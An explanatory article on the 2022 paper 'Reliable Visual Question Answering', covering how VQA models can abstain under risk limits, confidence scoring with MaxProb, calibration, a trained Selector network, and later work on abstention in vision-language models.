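# "Reliable Visual Question Answering: Abstain Rather Than Answer Incorrectly" (Whitehead et al., 2022)

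## How a visual question answering model can be allowed to decline

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image, such as what colour a shirt is, how many people sit at a table or what a label says. Standard VQA systems answer every question, however likely they are to be wrong. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead et al., 2022) proposes that a system should also be able to abstain, in effect replying "I don't know", and describes how to build and evaluate one that can. Spencer Whitehead and Suzanne Petryk contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Vedaad Shakib, Joseph Gonzalez, Trevor Darrell, Anna Rohrbach and Marcus Rohrbach. The seven worked at Meta AI and the University of California, Berkeley, and the paper appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022.

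Whitehead et al. mainly have in mind an assistant for people with visual impairments. In one of their examples, a standard model answers "DELL" to the question "What brand is this computer?" when the right answer is Compaq. A sighted user can glance at the machine and discard the answer. A blind user often has no way to check it and may act on it, with consequences that they say could range from mildly inconvenient to very serious. For such a user, a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. But a system could avoid misleading anyone by always abstaining, so they ask for two things: high accuracy on the questions the system answers, which they call reliability, and as few abstentions as possible.

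Anna Rohrbach, a co-author of the VQA paper, had already worked on related errors in image captioning. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured how often models name objects that are not in the picture. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), including Rohrbach, trained a captioning model that tends to write "person" when it is unsure of someone's gender. The VQA paper cites this behaviour as a form of abstention.

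It is less clear how many users would prefer the cautious system. Whitehead and colleagues cite a study of automatic captions by MacLeod and colleagues (2017), which found that some visually impaired people valued correctness more, while others valued coverage more. This is a reason to let the tolerance for error vary between users, as the VQA formulation does.

### From the reject option to questions about images

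The option to decline goes back to early work on machines that read printed characters. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes an optimum rule for rejecting an input and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow's solutions apply where the designer fully knows the probability distributions behind the data, which nobody does for photographs.

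El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the formal definitions of coverage (how much a classifier answers) and risk (how often it errs when it answers) that Whitehead et al. draw on, and they studied how far a classifier can lower its risk without giving up too much coverage. Their theory covers the noise-free case, in which some rule in the family being considered labels every input correctly. They focused on classifiers that must never err. The best strategy for such a classifier is to answer only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, the general guarantee disappears, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which even an error-free linear classifier has to reject everything. They concluded that very low risk may in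 general mean very high rejection. They also pointed out that the optimal strategy in their setting does not come from putting a threshold on a classifier's confidence, which is the usual shortcut and the one Whitehead et al. take.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to deep networks. The user sets an acceptable error rate. The procedure sorts a labelled sample by the network's confidence and searches for a confidence threshold at which a statistical bound on the error stays within that rate. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the resulting classifier answered on more than 78% of the images with an error below 1%. The error guarantee holds with 99.9% probability if new images come from the same distribution as the sample.

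*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) next applied abstention to text questions. The model was trained on one reading-comprehension dataset and tested on an even mixture of questions from that dataset and a different one. When the system used the model's own probabilities to decide what to answer, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A small separate classifier, trained to predict whether the model's answer was right, raised that to 56%. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* adopts this paper's threshold formulation and its practice of summarising a system by the area under its risk-coverage curve.

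Whitehead and colleagues claim to be the first to analyse reliability in this sense for VQA and to make it measurable. They give two reasons why moving from text or images alone to VQA involves more than changing the dataset. First, an image and a question can each be ordinary but hard in combination. A street scene is easy to recognise and "What time is it?" is easy to parse, but together they may require reading a clock face a few pixels wide. Second, a VQA answer can be partly right, so the error on a question can fall between zero and one. Their claim to be first is fairly narrow, since the decomposition into a model and a rejection rule, the threshold and the two measures all existed before. They also cite earlier work that computed precision and recall from the confidences of VQA models, which comes close to measuring risk and coverage.

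Most earlier work on declining in VQA dealt with questions that nobody could answer. The photograph may be too blurred, for example, or the question may ask about a dog when there is no dog. VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, includes labels for such cases. Selective prediction instead concerns the questions that a particular model would get wrong, including many that a person or a better model would find easy. Methods for one problem may not help with the other. When Kamath and colleagues used their confidence scores to detect unanswerable text questions, the trained classifier reached 54.0% accuracy and the model's own probabilities 53.1%, against 48.9% for always guessing the majority class. Adding unanswerable questions to the question-answering model's training data also left its selective prediction almost unchanged.

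In VQA the two kinds overlap more. Whitehead et al. focus on uncertainty specific to a model, but found that some of the questions on which their systems abstained were ambiguous or unanswerable for anyone. They regard such questions as an important part of what makes VQA hard.

### The selective model and how to score it

An input *x* consists of an image and a question. An ordinary VQA model is a function *f* that assigns to each input one answer from a set of candidates. The authors add a selection function *g*, whose value is 1 when the system should give the answer and 0 when it should withhold it. The pair makes up the selective model *h* = (*f*, *g*):

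*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 1
*h*(*x*) = ∅ (abstain) if *g*(*x*) = 0

They build *g* from a confidence function *g′*, which estimates how likely the model's answer is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fixed threshold γ. The system answers only when *g′*(*x*) ≥ γ. The confidence can be the probability that the model assigns to its top answer (MaxProb), or it can come from a separately trained network, the paper's Selector. In both cases *f* can be a model that someone else has already trained, because *g* only withholds some answers and never changes them. Using a finished model may limit performance, however. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who also worked with a finished classifier, thought it reasonable to assume that the best possible performance requires training *f* and *g* jointly.

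Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the average error on those questions:

coverage = (number of questions answered) / (number of questions asked)
risk = (sum of 1 − Acc over the questions answered) / (number of questions answered)

Acc is the VQA accuracy of the answer, a score between 0 and 1. Ten people answered each question in the dataset, and they do not always agree. For each of the ten possible groups of nine annotators, the benchmark awards one third of a point for each person who gave the same answer as the model, up to one point. It then averages the ten scores. If one person out of ten agrees with the model, the nine groups that include that person score 1/3, the remaining group scores 0, and the average is 0.3. Two matches give 0.6, three give 0.9, and four or more give 1.

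Risk therefore counts partial errors. An answer that three annotators gave still adds 0.1 to the total error, and a system that must stay at 1% risk needs nine fully correct answers to offset it. An answer that no annotator gave needs ninety-nine. Risk also counts disagreement between annotators as model error. If all ten annotators wrote something different, no answer could score more than 0.3.

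The following invented example has ten questions, sorted by the system's confidence. The last two columns give the coverage and risk when the threshold is set to a row's confidence, so the system answers that row's question and all those above it.

| Question | Confidence | Matching annotators | VQA accuracy | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 8 | 1.0 | 20% | 0% |
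| 3 | 0.90 | 9 | 1.0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 6 | 1.0 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.9 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.74 | 7 | 1.0 | 60% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.6 | 70% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.0 | 80% | 18.8% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 5 | 1.0 | 90% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 | 100% | 22.0% |

With a threshold of 0.85, the system answers four questions and makes no errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises coverage to 60% and risk to 1.7%. At 0.50, coverage is 80% and risk jumps to 18.8%, mostly because of question 8. Kamath and colleagues say that risk "usually" rises as the threshold falls, which is more exact than Whitehead and colleagues, who imply that it always does. The system answers question 9 correctly but with low confidence, so including it lowers the risk slightly.

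Coverage at a given risk, written C@R, is the largest share of questions that the system can answer while keeping its risk at or below R. In the example, C@1% is 40%, C@5% is 60% and C@20% is 90%. A user who cannot check answers would presumably care most about C@1%. To summarise all thresholds in one number, "Reliable Visual Question Answering" reports the area under the curve (AUC) of risk against coverage, where lower is better. Averaging the risk column gives a rough AUC of 6.8% for the example.

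Both measures depend on the order in which the confidence function ranks the answers, not on the size of the confidence values. If the same ten answers were ranked perfectly, with the six fully correct ones first, C@1% would rise from 40% to 60% and the average risk would fall to 4.3%, without any improvement in the answers themselves. The choice of *g′* is therefore worth studying separately from the quality of *f*.

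For every C@R figure in the paper, Whitehead and colleagues find the best threshold using the correct answers to the test questions, so that they can compare selection functions fairly. Someone running a real system has to fix the threshold beforehand. In a check with one of their models, thresholds chosen on separate data missed the intended risk by at most 0.26 percentage points. That is small for a 10% target, but at a 1% target the Selector's risk was 0.22 points too high, about a fifth more error than the user had asked for. The method does not offer the kind of guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv did. Whitehead and colleagues consider such guarantees complementary to their framework and leave combining the two to future work.

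### The data, the four models and a correction

The experiments use VQA v2, a standard dataset of photographs with questions and human answers. Its training part has 443,757 questions about 82,783 images, and the authors trained or fine-tuned the VQA models on it. The answers to the official test questions are not public, and without them nobody can compute risk. The authors therefore divided the official validation set into three parts that have no images in common:

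- 86,138 questions (40%) served to validate the VQA models and to train the selection functions.
- 21,878 questions (10%) served to validate the selection functions.
- 106,338 questions (50%) remained untouched until the final evaluation of the complete selective models.

A selection function must be trained on questions that the VQA model did not train on. A model answers more of its training questions correctly than new ones, so those questions would give the selection function too few mistakes to learn from, and perhaps untypical ones.

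Whitehead et al. tested four VQA models. Pythia, which won the 2018 VQA challenge, combines features of detected objects with features from a grid laid over the image. ViLBERT and VisualBERT are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. ViLBERT processes image and text in two streams and VisualBERT in one, and both went through general training on images with text before learning to answer questions. CLIP-ViL takes its visual features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and feeds them into the architecture that won the 2020 challenge. On the held-out half of the validation set, accuracy without abstention was 64.6% for Pythia, 67.5% for ViLBERT, 68.4% for VisualBERT and 70.0% for CLIP-ViL. The Pythia and CLIP-ViL results are averages over ten training runs. The ViLBERT and VisualBERT results come from single runs, because the authors had difficulty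 reproducing the published performance and used existing copies of the models. All four models treat VQA as classification, scoring each answer in a fixed list and choosing from among them. The experiments did not include models that compose their answers word by word, as current systems do.

The paper exists in three versions with different headline numbers. For the first two, from April and July 2022, Whitehead and colleagues scored the models against the default reference answers in MMF, the software framework they used. Those differ slightly from the annotators' answers; for instance, MMF replaces some answers that are missing from its vocabulary of about 3,000. For the third version, from October 2022, they scored the models against the original VQA v2 annotations.

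The main result is that CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) rises when the Selector replaces the model's own probabilities. It rose from 5.0% to 16.7% of questions in the first version of the paper, from 6.8% to 16.3% in the conference version, and from 6.8% to 15.6% after the correction. The baseline changed from 5.0% to 6.8% before the correction, in the revision that introduced averages over ten runs, which is a sign of how much C@1% can vary between runs. The correction lowered the Selector's figure by 0.7 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs, and reduced the gain from 2.4 times to 2.3 times. The conference abstract still gives the uncorrected 16.3%.

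## Why a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly

Every VQA classifier already produces something that can serve as a confidence score. For each question, the model gives a raw score *z* (a logit) to every answer in its list. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(answer *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

MaxProb uses the largest of these probabilities as the confidence *g′*. It is the natural baseline because it needs no extra training. It works well only if the model tends to give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

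### MaxProb at strict error limits

Although CLIP-ViL has an accuracy of 70.01%, Whitehead and colleagues found that with MaxProb and a 1% limit on risk it could answer only 6.83% of the test questions, about 7,260 out of 106,338. With perfect abstention the same model could answer 65.71%, or nearly 70,000. (This ceiling is below the accuracy because some of the 70.01% comes from partly right answers, which also add to the risk.)

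| Model | Accuracy | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% | Best possible C@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.63% | 5.84% | 24.03% | 39.71% | 68.63% | 60.27% |
| ViLBERT | 67.51% | 7.49% | 28.56% | 46.67% | 77.40% | 63.00% |
| VisualBERT | 68.44% | 6.85% | 30.34% | 49.22% | 79.33% | 63.96% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.01% | 6.83% | 34.08% | 54.00% | 82.30% | 65.71% |

The shortfall is worst at strict limits. At 20% risk, MaxProb gives CLIP-ViL 94% of the coverage that perfect abstention would allow. The share falls to 69% at 10% risk, 47% at 5% and 10% at 1%. The 20% limit is easy to meet because CLIP-ViL's error without abstention is 30%, and withholding the least confident 18% of its answers is enough to lower that to 20%. Under the 1% limit, the model answers 7,260 questions, and only about 73 of those answers can be entirely wrong. A few dozen confident mistakes can be enough to reach that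 limit, however well the model ranks the other 99,000 questions.

Higher accuracy did not guarantee higher coverage at 1% risk. ViLBERT was 2.50 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but covered 0.66 points more. This is weak evidence that ViLBERT is better at strict limits, because its figure comes from one run and CLIP-ViL's is an average of ten. Comparing CLIP-ViL with Pythia is more reliable, since both figures are ten-run averages. CLIP-ViL was 5.4 points more accurate than Pythia but covered only one point more. At the three looser risk limits, coverage rose with accuracy across all four models.

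### Calibration and ranking

A common remedy for untrustworthy probabilities is calibration, which adjusts them to match how often the answers are right. A calibrated model gets 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 right. Selective prediction instead requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun et al., 2025) describes a model whose confidence is always equal to its overall accuracy. Suppose it is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and its confidence is 0.7 on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so it must abstain on every question to stay within 1% risk.

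More varied scores do not necessarily help. A second model might assign 0.9 to 500 questions and get 450 right, and assign 0.5 to the other 500 and get 250 right. It is also calibrated and right 700 times, but 10% of its most confident answers are wrong, so its coverage at 1% risk is zero too. A third model assigns 0.6 to all 700 questions it gets right and 0.5 to the 300 it gets wrong. Its scores are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.55 lets it answer 70% of the questions without error.

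The best-known calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's logits by one number *T*. This can change how softmax probabilities rank the examples, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Suppose that on one question the top answer leads a single rival by 2 points, and on another it leads ten rivals by 6 points each. The top answers' softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98. With *T* = 2, they become 0.73 and 0.67, which reverses their order. Whitehead and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their experiments because, they wrote, it does not change the ranking and so cannot affect the risk-coverage curve.

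The omission probably made little difference in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to image classifiers, it made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance more than any other method they compared. They argue that a better ranking requires new information about each example, which rescaling one score cannot supply.

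Whitehead and colleagues used vector scaling instead. It gives each candidate answer its own multiplier *w* and offset *b*, so that the logit *z*ₖ becomes *w*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b*ₖ. They learned both from the questions set aside for training selection functions, kept the VQA model fixed, and applied MaxProb to the adjusted logits. If a model's confidence is too high for "yes" and too low for "tennis", vector scaling can lower one and raise the other, which changes how questions with different answers rank by confidence. It can also occasionally change the top answer, so accuracy shifts slightly.

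Whitehead et al. measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group. Because ECE is designed for questions with one right answer, they counted only the annotators' most frequent answer as correct.

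| Model | ECE, original | ECE, vector scaling | C@1%, original | C@1%, vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.1701 | 0.0938 | 5.84% | 6.22% |
| ViLBERT | 0.1457 | 0.1121 | 7.49% | 8.81% |
| VisualBERT | 0.1458 | 0.1169 | 6.85% | 9.72% |
| CLIP-ViL | 0.1974 | 0.1522 | 6.83% | 12.43% |

For CLIP-ViL, calibration error fell from 0.1974 to 0.1522 and coverage at 1% risk nearly doubled, but coverage at 10% risk barely changed, from 54.00% to 54.03%. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that better calibration appears to improve the trade-off between risk and coverage, provided that the method can change how answers are ranked by confidence. Their results contain little evidence that calibration itself is responsible, because Pythia had by far the largest fall in calibration error and the smallest gain in coverage, while VisualBERT had the smallest fall and the second-largest gain.

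Vector scaling may not help everywhere. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which it consistently made the ranking worse. But Wieczorek and colleagues also found gains in VQA, of between 2.3 and 2.7 points of coverage at 1% risk, when they applied it to three other conventionally trained models. The results may differ because VQA mixes very different kinds of answers, such as "yes", "2" and "frisbee", so a correction for each answer has more to fix. Nobody seems to have tested this.

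### Synonyms and false premises

A ranking can fail because right answers score too low or because wrong answers score too high. Whitehead and colleagues give examples of both.

Synonyms can lower a model's confidence in a right answer. When annotators were asked about the weather in one photograph, some wrote "sunny" and others "nice" or "clear". A model might give "sunny" a probability of 0.45 and "clear" 0.40, which adds up to 0.85 for good weather. MaxProb uses only the 0.45, and if that is below the threshold for answering, the model abstains even though "sunny" is correct.

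The softmax may be partly to blame. All four models learned to score each answer separately, using targets based on how many annotators gave it, and two synonyms can both have high targets. The softmax then makes all the answers share a total probability of 1. Wieczorek and colleagues worked with models whose output layer uses a sigmoid, which converts each logit to a value between 0 and 1 without regard to the others. With conventional training and MaxProb, one of these, ViLT, covered 10.58% of questions at 1% risk with an accuracy of 69.30%. That is more coverage than CLIP-ViL had, at slightly lower accuracy. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. (For sigmoid scores, the claim that temperature scaling cannot change the ranking is correct.)

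Wrong answers can score too high when a question does not fit the image. For the odd question "Is the bear wearing a helmet?", CLIP-ViL's wrong answer scored high enough that MaxProb did not abstain. In another example, the question assumed something false about the image, and MaxProb again did not abstain. Such a classifier has no answer that means "the question makes no sense", so it has to assign its probability to other answers. These mistakes are especially harmful when the risk limit is 1%.

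These examples make the mechanisms plausible but don't show how much they matter, because Whitehead and colleagues did not count how many withheld right answers had synonyms or how many confident errors came from false premises.

### Would better training solve the problem?

The problem might be limited to the few imperfect models described here, which date from 2018 to 2021, and training better ones might fix it. Wieczorek and colleagues, who include Marcus Rohrbach from the 2022 paper, tested a version of this idea by trying to improve the model's own uncertainty estimates during training instead of adding a separate component afterwards. The journal version of their paper came out in April 2026.

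Ordinary training looks for a single best value for each of a network's weights. Variational training learns a bell-shaped distribution for each weight, with a mean and a variance, by minimising

λ × (average loss over weights drawn from the distribution) + (distance of the distribution from a prior)

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. A wide distribution means that the data leave a weight's value fairly open. To answer a question, the system draws 64 sets of weights, runs the model once with each and averages the probabilities. Its confidence is the average for the top answer minus the standard deviation across the runs. If the runs give "yes" an average of 0.90 and nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the confidence is 0.88. If they disagree widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20, it is 0.70.

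Wieczorek and colleagues trained ViLT and two sizes of a stronger model, BEiT-3, on VQA v2. The table gives coverage at 1% risk, averaged over three training runs. AdamW is the conventional training method. Dropout, the fairest comparison, also runs the model 64 times, but with random parts of the network switched off.

| Model | AdamW, one run | AdamW with dropout, 64 runs | Variational, one run at the mean weights | Variational, 64 runs |
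|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 10.58% | 16.63% | 13.32% | 19.68% |
| BEiT-3 base | 18.55% | 20.11% | 21.98% | 24.66% |
| BEiT-3 large | 32.15% | 34.52% | 35.35% | 37.05% |

Accuracy hardly changed (for BEiT-3 large it went from 78.59% to 78.89%), so almost all of the gain came from better confidence scores. Dropout alone supplied about two thirds of ViLT's improvement, which suggests that averaging many runs helps even without variational training. Subtracting the standard deviation added about a point or less for each model. The single-run version takes little compute but is less dependable. On NLVR2, a different visual reasoning task, it cut BEiT-3 large's coverage from 41.14% to 31.07%, although the 64-run version raised it to 49.24%.

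The objection is therefore partly right, since a better model helps a great deal. At 1% risk, conventionally trained BEiT-3 large covers nearly five times as many questions as CLIP-ViL did with MaxProb. But even with variational training, it reaches less than half the coverage that perfect abstention would allow. A separately trained Selector on top of the conventional model did somewhat better than variational training, at 39.53%. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence remains a problem. Coverage also varies by question type. When the overall risk limit is 1%, the variational BEiT-3 large answers 58.9% of yes/no questions but only 13.2% of questions about numbers.

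They also found that training for accuracy can make a model less reliable. During training, performance at strict risk limits started to decline first, then performance at looser limits, and finally accuracy. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore keep one whose confidence scores have already worsened. Wieczorek and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring average coverage at risks from 1% to 5%.

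### Newer vision-language models

The models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers. Newer vision-language models write their replies, so developers can let a model abstain either by obtaining a confidence score and applying a threshold, as in MaxProb, or by letting it reply that it cannot tell. A model might do well at one and badly at the other, so results for the two need to stay separate. The studies below predate the strongest models of late 2026.

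In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested confidence thresholds on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames and reported its confidence from 0 to 1. When it answered nearly everything, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. A threshold of 0.71 reduced that to 9.4% while covering 63.7% of the questions, and a threshold of 0.92 reduced it to 1.9% while covering 17.3%. The last error rate is based on only 52 answers, one of them wrong, so the study provides little evidence about a 1% limit.

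Ortiz then cut the video to six frames. Average stated confidence barely fell, from 0.832 to 0.804, and the probability of the top answer, which he obtained with a separate prompt, rose slightly from 0.870 to 0.876. He concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect a lack of evidence, but this test supports that only weakly. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames often did not matter and a large drop in confidence would have been wrong. At the 0.71 threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9% and coverage fell by ten points, which is roughly what a user would want. His stronger evidence comes from showing the model only the first half of each video, which lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3% but the average top probability by just 0.01.

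The results are worse for models that can abstain. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered indoor scenes with one object in front of another and asked about the hidden object's size, depth or position. The options included "Cannot determine", which was the correct answer when less than 5% of the object was visible. In those cases, GPT-4o chose it 63.6% of the time, Gemini 3.0 Flash 51.4%, GPT-5.4 21.1% and GPT-5-mini 8.4%. Random guessing would have scored 23.3%.

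GPT-4o's lead came with the lowest accuracy of the eight models on answerable questions (43.7%, against 66.2% for GPT-5-mini). Prompting produced a similar tradeoff. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to check first whether the object was visible, correct abstentions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. The prompt mostly made the model more likely to abstain, rather than better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

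Models also rarely abstain unless prompted to. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) altered image-based exam questions so that the evidence was missing or contradictory. Under a standard prompt, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of these questions, Qwen 2.5-32B-VL on 4.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. A prompt that spelled out the consequences of wrong answers raised Claude's abstention rate to 41.7%, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only one point.

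Both studies used questions that nobody could answer and mainly measured whether the model declined in words, so neither shows that these models' confidence scores rank answers badly. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that simple confidence thresholds handled abstention better than the models' own replies under a standard prompt. The scores may therefore contain information that the replies do not reflect, although the thresholds had an advantage because they were set with knowledge of the right answers.

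## Training a separate network to judge the answer

MaxProb reduces everything a model has computed about a question to one probability. The Selector, the main method in "Reliable Visual Question Answering", is a small second network that uses much more of that information to predict how accurate the answer is. Whitehead and colleagues use this prediction as the confidence *g′* and apply a threshold to it, as they do with MaxProb.

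### How the Selector works

Whitehead and colleagues first freeze the answering model, so that training the Selector cannot change any answer. For each question, they then take four sets of numbers from inside the model:

- the answer representation, which consists of the raw scores for all the candidate answers
- the question representation, which encodes the wording of the question
- the image representation, which in CLIP-ViL already depends partly on the question, because the question influences how the model processes the picture
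- the combined representation, which merges image and question and is what the model's last layer uses to score the answers

A separate small layer turns each of the four inputs into 512 numbers. The Selector joins the results into one list of 2,048 numbers and feeds it to a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer. A final layer produces the confidence score.

Whitehead and colleagues train the Selector by regression, with the answer's VQA accuracy as the target. Labeling each answer right or wrong would be the simplest method, but regression lets the Selector learn to rank an answer that scores 0.9 above one that scores 0.3. This matters because the second answer adds seven times as much to the total error (0.7 versus 0.1).

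The Selector trains on the 86,138 questions set aside from the validation set, which the answering model has not trained on. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, tested how much this separation matters. Their CLIP-ViL model scored 87.4% on its own training questions and about 71% on new ones. A Selector trained on the same questions as the model therefore saw too few mistakes, and covered only 6.45% of test questions at 1% risk, barely more than MaxProb (5.54%). A Selector trained on separate questions covered 15.79%.

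### What it gained

The Selector beat MaxProb for all four models at every risk limit Whitehead and colleagues tested. The table shows each model's coverage with the Selector, and in brackets the gain over MaxProb in percentage points.

| Model | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8.30% (+2.46) | 25.87% (+1.84) | 41.71% (+2.00) | 71.37% (+2.74) |
| ViLBERT | 11.26% (+3.77) | 31.07% (+2.51) | 48.24% (+1.57) | 77.59% (+0.19) |
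| VisualBERT | 10.67% (+3.82) | 33.07% (+2.73) | 50.50% (+1.28) | 79.60% (+0.27) |
| CLIP-ViL | 15.66% (+8.83) | 37.92% (+3.84) | 55.81% (+1.81) | 82.74% (+0.44) |

With the Selector, CLIP-ViL could answer about 16,650 of the 106,338 test questions (15.66%) at 1% risk, up from about 7,260. At 20% risk, the gain was only 0.44 points, or about 470 questions. The Selector helped every model except Pythia most at the strictest risk limit. CLIP-ViL's 15.66% is still less than a quarter of the 65.71% that perfect abstention would allow.

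MaxProb is also a weak baseline. Vector scaling, a much simpler method than the Selector, raised CLIP-ViL's coverage to 12.43% using the same extra questions. That is nearly two thirds of the Selector's gain over MaxProb. The remaining 3.23 points far exceed the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for both methods.

### What the Selector needs to see

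Whitehead and colleagues trained versions of the Selector without some of its inputs to find out which ones mattered. The results come from one CLIP-ViL model and the 21,878 questions reserved for validating selection functions, so they are not directly comparable with the test results above. MaxProb covered 3.32% of these questions at 1% risk.

| Input to the Selector | C@1% | C@5% | C@20% |
|---|---|---|---|
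| Image alone | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.18% |
| Question alone | 0.02% | 10.78% | 76.33% |
| Answer scores | 5.08% | 34.61% | 81.98% |
| Image representation influenced by the question | 11.41% | 35.34% | 80.57% |
| Combined representation | 13.26% | 32.88% | 80.23% |
| All four | 12.92% | 36.29% | 82.27% |
| All four, trained to classify answers as right or wrong | 6.51% | 34.87% | 81.58% |

The question alone is surprisingly informative at 20% risk, presumably because some kinds of question are much easier than others. At 1% risk it is almost useless, allowing the model to answer only 0.02% of questions, or about four. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that reliable VQA requires information about the image and question together, and the results at strict risk limits support this. The evidence for using all four inputs is weaker. Adding the other inputs to the combined representation helped at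 the looser limits, but the combined representation alone did slightly better at 1% risk, though that difference is too small to mean much.

Replacing regression with right-or-wrong classification halved coverage at 1% risk but reduced it by less than a percentage point at 20% risk. The Selector's internal design mattered less, as the standard version covered 12.92% of questions at 1% risk, compared with 10.38% for a one-layer version and 13.25% for a four-layer transformer.

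The Selector learns from 86,138 labelled questions that MaxProb never uses, an advantage these comparisons do not address. When Whitehead and colleagues used those questions to train the answering model instead, its accuracy rose from 69.70% to 70.52%. MaxProb's coverage at 1% risk rose from 3.32% to 6.57%, about half of the Selector's 12.92%. At 20% risk, however, the retrained model had higher coverage than the Selector, at 83.25% compared with 82.27%. The better use of extra labels therefore depends on how many errors the user will accept.

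### Which questions it adds

A selection function could reach high coverage by answering only easy questions. Whitehead and colleagues checked for this using difficulty labels from earlier work, with thresholds set for a heavy penalty on wrong answers. Compared with MaxProb, the Selector answered 1.1 times as many questions that need no image, 1.4 times as many simple questions about the image and 2.4 times as many difficult ones.

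*Appendix to Reliable Visual Question Answering* gave the last figure as 9.6 for the conference, before the correction to the reference answers. The correction changed those answers only slightly, so such a large drop suggests that MaxProb answered very few difficult questions in the first place, which makes the ratio unstable. The 2.4 is also partly due to the Selector answering more questions of every kind.

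The Selector did better than MaxProb in some cases and worse in others. It accepted the correct answer "sunny", which MaxProb had withheld, and abstained on the question about the bear's helmet. But on a question where MaxProb abstained, the Selector accepted "urban" as the setting of a bus that all ten annotators had placed in a rural area.

### Learning from other models' mistakes

Setting questions aside for the Selector means that the answering model cannot learn from them, and that the Selector cannot learn from the much larger set used to train the answering model. Dancette and colleagues, who include Marcus Rohrbach, proposed a way around this called Learning from Your Peers:

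1. Divide all the training questions into ten parts that have no images in common.
2. Train ten models, the "peers", each on nine of the parts.
3. Have each peer answer the questions in the part it has not seen, and score its answers.
4. Train the final answering model on all ten parts and freeze it.
5. Train the Selector on all ten parts too, using the final model's internal representations as input and the peers' scores as targets.

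If a peer gets an unseen question wrong, the question is probably hard for this type of model, even if the final model has memorised the answer. Training requires more computation with this method, but only the final model and its Selector run when a user asks a question. For OFA-Base, a pretrained model, two peers gave 27.64% coverage at 1% risk, nearly the same as the 27.71% with ten.

The next table gives coverage at 1% risk on the ordinary VQA v2 test questions. OFA is a newer model than CLIP-ViL and generates its answer piece by piece, though its developers restrict it to a fixed list of answers.

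| Model | MaxProb | Selector, separate data | Selector, same data as the model | Selector, peers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 5.54% | 15.79% | 6.45% | 18.40% |
| OFA-Base | 14.88% | 23.78% | 26.64% | 27.71% |
| OFA-Large | 16.31% | 30.86% | 31.47% | 32.92% |

Dancette and colleagues point out that 32.92% is double the previous best of 15.79%. Most of that increase comes from the better answering model, since OFA-Large already reached 30.86% with an ordinary Selector and the new training method added only about two points. The results also show that a Selector does not always need separate data. Both OFA models did better when they and their Selectors shared all the training questions, probably because the models had memorised less. OFA-Base scored 82.9% on its training questions and 75.2% on new ones, a gap less than half the size of CLIP-ViL's.

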